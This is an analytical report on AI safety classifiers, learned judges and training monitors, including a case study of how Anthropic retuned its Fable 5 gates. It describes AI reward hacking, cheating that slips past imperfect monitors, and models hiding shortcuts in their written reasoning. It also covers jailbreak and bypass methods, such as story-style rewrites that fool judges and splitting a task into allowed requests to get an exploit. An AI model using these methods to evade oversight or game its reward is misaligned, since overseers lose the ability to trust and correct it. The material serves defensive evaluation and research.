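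Most of the savings come from the first stage. If running the main classifier on every exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the earlier cascade took about 0.43 units. Its first classifier used 0.33, or 77% of the total, and the main classifier used 0.10 because only about 10% of traffic was escalated to it. The production system uses a probe as its first stage, which takes almost no compute, so its total is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

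The second stage does not simply overrule the first. The system combines their raw scores, from before the conversion to a range between 0 and 1:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

With a hypothetical threshold of 1, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of 0 would give a combined score of 1.65, and the system would refuse the exchange even though the classifier was undecided. A strong signal from one stage can therefore make up for a weak one from the other. The system combines the scores only when the probe escalates an exchange, so an exchange that scores too low on the probe still passes without a second check.

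### Do the stages miss different attacks?

Anthropic trained the probe and the exchange classifier on the same kind of data, so the two could easily share blind spots. In the experiments that led to the production system, the training labels even came from another Constitutional Classifier, although the researchers report that the original labels worked about as well.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the external classifier ranked exchanges less similarly than two external classifiers did. They tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work they had never used for training. Combining the probe with the external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers. Since all of these classifiers were trained on similar data, a gate's input seems to have some effect on which attacks it misses.

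This evidence is limited because a rank correlation covers all the scores, while the danger comes from the few attacks that score low on both gates. The researchers also chose the weight for each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it, though equal weights did almost as well when combining the probe and the classifier. The exchanges were a fixed set, and nobody had written them to defeat this combination.

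In the first study, attacks using a sample of the red teamers' prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude without classifiers, 2% with the request classifier, and 0.5% with both. The answer classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the request classifier had let through.

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied the question more directly, and their results were less encouraging. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, and ran a separate adaptive attack against each one, using 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a guard model, two activation probes and several simpler filters.

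Some requests are easier than others even without a safeguard, so the researchers measured a baseline by attacking the unguarded model several times and comparing which requests succeeded in each run. The correlation between runs was 0.62. The researchers couldn't reliably distinguish the correlation for any of the 21 pairs of safeguards from this baseline. Request difficulty accounted for 71% of the association among pairs that didn't include the guard model.

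These correlations show whether the same requests were vulnerable when the attacking program could write a different prompt for each safeguard. The formula for two gates requires each gate's verdict on the same prompt, so the correlations can't be used in it directly. The estimates were also imprecise, with a typical interval about 0.34 wide, so the study could have missed moderate differences between pairs.

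Measuring the whole stack avoids this difficulty. Where the data were precise enough to tell, more attacks succeeded against the assembled stack than the researchers had estimated from results for the separate safeguards. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with 60% estimated the same way.

Much of the stack's protection came from the guard model, which cut the success rate of the main attack from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the computing budget. An operator who had tested only against the main attack would have greatly overestimated how well the guard model, and therefore the whole stack, resisted attacks.

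## Small learned judges in evaluation and training

Learned judges act as gates during development, where each verdict decides what happens to an answer:

- In a safety evaluation, testers send harmful prompts to a model and a judge labels each answer. The share it labels harmful becomes the model's attack success rate, so every miss makes the model look safer.
- In data selection, the judge decides which answers developers keep as training examples.
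- In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge overrates some kind of bad answer, the model learns to write more of them.

### Judges outside their training format

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared four early fine-tuned judges with GPT-4, a leading model at the time. The judges had 7 or 13 billion parameters. Some had learned to pick the better of two answers, and others to grade a single answer.

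The judges did well on their own test sets. JudgeLM was 82% accurate, compared with 84% for GPT-4, and Prometheus's grades matched the labels more closely than GPT-4's did. But GPT-4 had supplied the labels for both tests, so the results mostly show how well the small models copied GPT-4.

The judges did much worse on multi-turn conversations and on LLMBar, a set of paired answers. In LLMBar's misleading pairs, the wrong answer is more polished, for example longer or more fluent. The table shows accuracy, with a range for the four sets of misleading pairs.

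| Judge | Several turns | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 49% | 62% | 23–47% |
| PandaLM | 55% | 59% | 17–43% |
| Auto-J | 52% | 70% | 21–47% |
| Prometheus | 53% | 53% | 17–33% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 94% | 64–77% |

The small judges got fewer than half of the pairs right on every misleading set, which is worse than guessing, so they tended to prefer the polished answer even when it was wrong. This is another shortcut, which their own test sets had not exposed.

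Fine-tuning also made the judges less responsive to instructions. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept to their usual output format. Auto-J's accuracy stayed at about 87% when it was asked specifically about toxicity. But a prompt about safety raised its accuracy on another dataset from 72% to 87%, so it still responded to some instructions.

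The researchers then trained new models on the same data, including some that could only output a label. On JudgeLM's test, the label-only version of the same base model did as well as the version that wrote out its verdict, and DeBERTa, a much older type of model, scored a point lower. They concluded that a fine-tuned judge is in effect a classifier for one task. To address this, they built a cascade that sends the judge's least confident cases to GPT-4, and it matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost.

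All of these models are now obsolete, but newer judges can be rigid too. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, some general models and some built for safety. The judges could learn from new information in the prompt, but they rarely changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety contradicted what they had already learned. A developer who relaxes a policy and pastes the new version into the judge's prompt may therefore keep getting verdicts based on the old one. Other prompt changes can have large effects. Fomin found that different instructions moved one judge's recall from 11% to 93%.

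### The same answer in another style

A judge can also change its verdict when only the style of an answer changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human annotators then labelled the rewritten answers, and their labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed which answers were harmful.

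Bullet points made every judge slightly more accurate. Stories had a larger effect:

| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The first three judges flagged fewer stories of both kinds, so a lower threshold might recover some of the misses. Llama Guard became slightly stricter. There were only 50 harmful answers, so each one changes the miss rate by two percentage points. WildGuard's five additional misses could be due to chance, but the twelve additional misses by HarmBench's judge would be hard to explain by chance.

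Errors like these can distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to half of a set of prompts, but one writes plainly and the other writes stories. At the error rates in the table, HarmBench's judge would give the first an attack success rate of 55% (0.5 × 88% + 0.5 × 22%) and the second 39% (0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 14%), so the second would look much safer although it is equally harmful.

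An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If the judge flags a share m of all answers, the true share of harmful answers is

h = (m − F) / (R − F)

where R is the judge's recall and F is its false positive rate. Both rates must come from answers in the same style as the ones in the evaluation. If the evaluator used the rates for plain answers to correct the storytelling model's 39%, the estimate would be 26%, even further from the true 50%.

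Eiras and colleagues also found that text added to an answer on purpose could mislead some judges far more than a change of style.

### One classifier as both filter and judge

Even a judge with known error rates is uninformative if it has already filtered the answers it grades. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier blocks 80 of the harmful ones, so the other 20 reach users. If the developer uses the same classifier and threshold to count the harmful answers that got through, the count will be zero, as it would be if the classifier had blocked only ten.

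A second judge helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If the first judge misses 20 harmful answers, a second that catches 90% of harmful answers in general but only half of those the first missed will find ten of them.

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, used the same small classifier to filter a model's answers and to judge whether the final answers were harmful. The study added safety instructions and the classifier to Mistral 7B, then searched 48 combinations of instructions and filter settings for the best one. The classifier read each prompt and answer together, and if its score was high enough, the software replaced the answer with a standard refusal. Abdulkadir acknowledges that any blind spot in the classifier affects both the filter and the measurements.

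With no added instructions, the classifier counted 98% of jailbreak attempts as successful without the filter and 90% with it. The 90% is surprisingly high, because the filter should have replaced most of the answers that the classifier considered harmful. The most likely explanation is that the classifier flags a jailbreak prompt even when the answer is a refusal. If so, the 90% is a poor measure of how often the attacks worked.

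The settings are also confusing, because the "strict" filter is more permissive than the "mild" one. The strict filter blocks only answers that score at least 0.8, while the mild one blocks those that score at least 0.5. The measured success rate for malware requests was still lower with the strict filter (38%) than with the mild one (44%), but chance could easily produce that difference on 50 prompts.

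Searching for the best combination makes a shared blind spot more serious. The combination with the lowest measured harm may be the safest, or it may be the one whose harmful answers the classifier misses most often.

### Retrying until the judge accepts

The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a system retries a task until a judge accepts the result. If the judge wrongly passes 2% of bad answers, the chance that it passes at least one of 50 independent bad attempts is

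1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

The arithmetic is the same as for an attacker who keeps trying, but it applies even when nobody intends harm, as when a coding agent resubmits its work after every rejection.

The share of accepted answers that are bad depends on how difficult the task is. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 2% of bad ones, and the system stops at the first acceptance.

| Attempts that are good | Average attempts until acceptance | Accepted answers that are bad |
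|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 10% | 9 | 17% |
| 1% | 35 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 48 | 96% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, with good answers as the rare cases. The same judge can therefore be reliable on easy tasks and almost useless on tasks the model rarely gets right. A developer who tests the judge only on easy tasks would miss this.

Limiting the number of attempts reduces how often the system accepts a bad answer. If 1% of attempts are good and the system gives up after five, it accepts a bad answer on about 9% of tasks, compared with 69% without a limit. But 69% of the answers it accepts are still bad, so the limit mainly replaces wrong answers with admitted failures.

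In practice, the system's attempts, like an attacker's, aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. If the judge explains its rejections, the system can change its answers toward ones the judge wrongly accepts.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Some systems keep the highest-scoring of n answers instead of the first acceptable one. This method, called best-of-n sampling, selects for the judge's errors as well as for quality. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. On average, half of any gain in score then reflects a gain in quality. Picking the best of 100 answers would raise the average score by about 3.5 standard deviations of quality, but quality itself by only about 1.8.

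More selection never makes quality worse in this simple model, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that it can in practice. Human labels would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

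The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the model's distribution of answers from its starting point, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. With d as the square root of KL, the gold score was

- for best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

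R is 0 for the original model. The constant α describes how quickly optimisation improves answers at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors eventually reduce that gain. The best stopping point is where the slope of R is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-n, KL depends only on the number of answers:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

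With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formulas give these gold scores:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred answers, and choosing from 60,000 gives a slightly worse result than choosing from 100.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they then tested it on up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference. These results are a reason to be cautious about small judges trained on few labels, even if they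 look adequate on a fixed test set.

Contrary to expectation, a larger language model over-optimised no more than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL. Also unexpectedly, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point worked much like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given KL, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their training settings. The same KL limit can't be used for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL for the same improvement.

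The gold model stood in for human judgement, so the study measured how far a proxy departs from another model. A proxy could depart further from human judgement. Later work has supported the general shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, so the exact formula is less certain than the curve's rise and fall.

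*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect. A developer would still need such a law to decide how many labels to buy.

Over-optimisation can produce odd habits of style. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models on counselling and creative writing, adding penalties as new habits appeared. It added one for "em-dash interjection inflation" at step 152 of a 200-step run and one for "escalating-revelation chain padding" at step 180, so problems were still emerging late in training.

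### Penalties from an imperfect monitor

Penalising each bad habit requires another gate to detect it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses a model that earns reward for completing a task and loses some whenever a monitor catches it breaking a rule. If breaking the rule still earns more reward on average, training favours breaking it.

Suppose cheating adds one point to the model's reward and detection subtracts five. Cheating then raises the average reward if the monitor detects fewer than 20% of cheats. A monitor that catches 60% would therefore discourage cheating at first. But if the model finds a form of cheating that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, that form earns half a point more on average than honest work, and training will make it more common. The monitor's average recall before training doesn't measure this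 risk, because training concentrates the model's cheating in the cases the monitor misses.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, likewise warn that a monitor can be useful early in training but fail to detect cheating later. Their alternative to penalising detected cheating is to direct what the model learns from it into a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In their experiments this also prevented cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

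Penalties sometimes work. *hacktrace* (2026) used a detector of cheating on coding tasks as a penalty during training. On tasks held out from training, 16% to 17% of attempts were honest and passed a hidden check of correctness, compared with 3% to 6% without the penalty. A weak penalty gave only 6%, which fits Baum's argument that the penalty has to outweigh the gain. When training continued to step 360, the study's own judge classified only about 1% of attempts late in the run as cheats, which suggests that the model had not learned to evade the detector by then.

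A model might also learn to seek its grader's approval on any task. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this by taking versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and teaching them that their grader wanted one thing and their users or another authority wanted something else. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect, so it may depend on the model or on how developers train it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make traits like this more common.

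### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can check it for signs of cheating. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to look for cheating on coding tasks during a training run. The monitor did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it had only the actions and outputs.

Training can damage this source of evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

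- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% refers to the model's vocabulary, so it doesn't mean that the model took fewer shortcuts. If shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because those features don't count shortcuts directly. But a monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious terms would have indicated a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

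The case shows how a penalty can change the text a judge reads. It isn't direct evidence about small learned judges, because the passage Cheng quotes gives no details of the grader.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the change in the other run, and Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. But hiding the reasoning may not always protect it. In the toy experiments of *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models only for mentioning a certain form of cheating in their final output, and the models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too.

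## Retuning after launch: the classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and changed its gates several times over the next six months, explaining most of the changes publicly. Fable 5 is therefore an unusually well-documented case of a developer trading false alarms against misses on a live service, although nearly all the figures come from Anthropic.

### A wide safety margin

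Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of vetted users. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three subjects that Fable 5's classifiers would look for: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

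Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers flag many requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this band of requests a safety margin and says it was much wider than on any earlier model. A margin catches more harmful requests and gives some protection against jailbreaks. If harmful requests usually score about 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3, a disguised request that scores 0.5 would still be flagged, but so would every harmless request that scores above 0.3.

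In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers should distinguish.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow |

The margin mostly covers the third category, but Anthropic expected it to catch some benign requests too.

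At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags, and a session can contain many requests, so it is not a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, and Anthropic had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to go to Opus 4.8. As in the earlier example of the biology researchers, the average can be low even when a gate blocks one group most of the time.

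### Forty-three blocked exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test by an anonymous author, measured how unevenly the classifiers blocked questions. It gave Fable 5 the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from the MMLU exam set, 120 in total. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
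| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

The classifiers blocked 72% of the questions from the life sciences and chemistry, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and none of the others. The overall rate of 36% means little, because it depends on the author's choice to take half the questions from those fields.

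High-school biology did worse than virology, which the author emphasises, but with 15 questions each, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The test also used only one client, Claude Code, at one point in time. Blocked questions there returned an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8, so Claude Code users could lose more than Anthropic's description of the fallback suggests.

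Anthropic later wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so the test mostly measured the downsides of that decision. The results also don't show that the classifier was malfunctioning.

Other testers found a similar pattern. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The exam test had no blocks in computer security, probably because its questions asked only for textbook knowledge, which Anthropic classes as benign.

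Outside measurements can also go out of date quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on a Wednesday but got a normal answer when the article appeared.

### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which made the model's help less effective on requests about developing frontier language models without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic reversed the decision within two days of launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the change in a note dated June 11.

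Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's reasons for first making the safeguard invisible. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can target requests more narrowly, which it said let it launch quickly with very few false positives.

The argument is sound but incomplete. Someone who sees every fallback can keep rewording a request until one version gets through, so the developer has to flag similar wordings too, including harmless ones. If the verdict is hidden, that person doesn't know which wording worked.

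But hiding the verdict also hides the gate's mistakes. A user whose harmless request triggers the safeguard gets a worse answer and may conclude that the model is bad at the task. Outsiders could not have run the 120-question test on such a gate by counting error messages, and users could not directly check the claim of very few false positives. A benchmark could also understate the model's abilities without the tester knowing why.

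Anthropic apologised and said it had made the wrong tradeoff. It would now visibly send flagged requests about model development to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

### The June bypass

On June 12, the US government applied export controls to both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

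Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. By this account, the researchers had entered the safety margin but not reached the dangerous capabilities behind it. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. It reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the old and new safeguards, agreed that they were extremely strong.

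Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

The 99% is recall on one known technique and does not show how well the classifier handles others. The downside falls on ordinary programmers, who far outnumber the people who use that technique.

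Harmless biology questions still triggered fallbacks after the model returned. The software engineer Addy Osmani lists several, including "What is a cell?" and a request for help with nicotine withdrawal. Osmani suspects the export-control review made the filters more sensitive. That may be true of coding, but Anthropic had been rerouting most biology requests since launch.

### The August biology update

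On August 7, Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and then retrained the classifier on new data.

New training data can make a classifier better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, which raising the threshold cannot do. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate.

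Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, ten of them for harmful requests, and the new one causes 150. We can't tell from the fallback count how many of those 150 are for harmful requests.

| Classifier | Fallbacks | Harmful requests caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| New, if it misses none of the ten | 150 | 10 | 6.7% |
| New, if it misses all ten | 150 | 0 | 0% |

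Both versions of the new classifier reduce fallbacks by 85%. When harm is rare, a count of fallbacks says almost nothing about misses.

The update mainly helped people with questions about health or schoolwork. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. It planned to give professional researchers access through vetting. Access would then depend on the user's identity, which should distinguish a researcher from an attacker even if both write the same request.

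### Fable 5.1 and cybersecurity

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with revised cybersecurity safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same figure as roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, which is a different measure because interventions include correct blocks.

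Axios also reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This figure probably refers to the August improvement, not a second one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the new model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

Part of the reduction in cybersecurity blocks came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks searches in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Fable 5.1 can therefore correctly allow a request that Fable 5 correctly blocked under the old rules. The new rules may also permit some of what Anthropic trained the July classifier to block.

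The classifiers also seem to make fewer mistakes on work that was always allowed. Anthropic took cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks than its predecessor.

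### Evidence on misses

Anthropic did publish evidence about how often the cybersecurity classifiers miss harmful requests. The Fable 5.1 card reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" a test of such requests, so they flagged all or nearly all of them. The accompanying text doesn't give the number of requests in the test, and a small test would be weak evidence that misses are rare.

Another of the card's tests may miss some requests. To measure how often vulnerability searches are blocked, Anthropic sampled traffic flagged by its monitoring probes and had a language model grade it. Fable 5.1's gate is a cascade modelled on the one Cunningham and colleagues built, and its first stage is also a probe. If both kinds of probe miss the same requests, the test leaves those requests out.

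Tests with attackers are more informative. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 400 calls to the model per task, told it when the safeguards blocked a call, and let it return to an earlier point and try again. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. If Anthropic had reduced false positives only by raising a threshold, attacks would probably have succeeded more often, so this result is the best published evidence that the classifiers themselves improved. The evidence comes from eight runs per model on tasks that Anthropic designed.

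Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack the safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and could not produce anything that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. By the 3/n rule, the second result is compatible with a success rate of up to 3%.

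Trajectory Labs exposed a limit that changing the threshold would not remove. A gate that classifies each conversation separately can classify every request correctly and still miss the plan behind them. In ten sessions, the testers divided a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, without showing Fable 5.1 the overall goal. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as much without help.

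Anthropic's summary of its robustness results also changed. At the end of June, the company wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In the September card, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for either model. Under its definition, a critical jailbreak must be broad, easy to find and easy to use, so a universal jailbreak that took months of expert work might not count.

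### Self-assessment after the answer

On October 16, Anthropic described another layer, which it had been using since June, in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude assesses the conversation it has just taken part in. It records whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model's processed version of the conversation is still in memory.

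On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. The stronger classifier was a language model with written instructions, so these figures measure agreement between two models.

The true recall could be higher or lower. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. Self-assessment would catch 624 of the 800, plus anywhere from none to all of the other 200, so its recall could be between 62% and 82%. The false positive rate is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. If the stronger classifier also missed such a case, the comparison would count a correct flag as a false positive.

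According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, Anthropic first trained Claude to imitate assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then used reinforcement learning that partly rewarded agreement with that model's priority scores. If the classifier used for comparison was closely related to Mythos Preview, some of the 78% would reflect shared habits, as with the small judges that learned from GPT-4.

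Two other results in the report are more encouraging. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell. Among four models of different sizes, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. This gives some reason to expect the method to improve as models do, although recall is presumably still measured against another classifier.

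Self-assessment worked poorly as a live gate, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. According to the report, this is because attackers who see a block can work out what caused it and try again. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background. Like the hidden safeguard from June, a background flag benefits from secrecy, but it doesn't secretly make the user's answer worse.

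Because harm is rare, most individual flags would probably be false even at a 1% false positive rate. Anthropic therefore groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. If an honest account has 50 conversations a day and false alarms are independent, its chance of getting five or more flags in a day is about 1 in 7,000. An account with 50 harmful conversations would get about 39 flags.

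Real false alarms aren't independent. For example, a virologist's conversations are often similar, so a classifier that wrongly flags one will probably flag many. Grouping removes scattered errors but can make systematic ones look like persistent misuse, and reviewers then have to recognise them as errors.

The method has found serious cases. According to 凤凰网, one investigation found that a single API customer had committed more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, and another in September led Anthropic to a group that was automating romance and investment scams. These cases show that the layer catches misuse, but they don't show how much it misses.

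### Who can check the error rates

Grouping flags requires stored data. At launch, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify false positives. For business customers that don't allow a supplier to keep their conversations, Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta on November 24. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as a way to detect misuse across many requests while the data stay in the customer's own cloud.

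Outsiders can measure only some of a gate's errors. Anyone with an account can repeat the 120 exam questions after an update and count the blocks, so users could check at least part of the claimed fall in false positives. Measuring misses requires a large set of harmful requests, permission to send them, and experts to judge the answers. For Fable 5, most of the published evidence on misses comes from Anthropic or from testers it hired.

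Government testers are an exception, though their results also come from Anthropic. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that over 1,000 hours of attacks in a public reward programme had produced no universal jailbreak, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

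## Tests a gate should pass before deployment

No single test covers every way a gate can fail, so an operator needs several, each with a pass condition fixed before anyone sees the results.

Suppose an operator wants to add a gate to a service that handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. The gate must miss fewer than 5% of known harms (the kinds its policy names) and wrongly block fewer than 0.05% of harmless exchanges. A gate at both limits would block 95 harmful exchanges a day and about 500 harmless ones. Eight tests would cover the main failures.

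| Test | Failure it catches | Data it needs | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and labeller agreement | Labels too inconsistent to measure a 5% miss rate | 500 cases, many near the policy's boundary, each with two labels | Under 1% of cases still in dispute after a third opinion |
| Whole sources held out | A classifier that recognises datasets | 208 harmful cases from each of several unseen sources | At most 5 misses per source |
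| False positives on real traffic | Too many wrongful blocks, overall or for one group of users | 40,000 recent exchanges, plus 930 from each of ten groups | At most 12 false flags overall and 2 per group |
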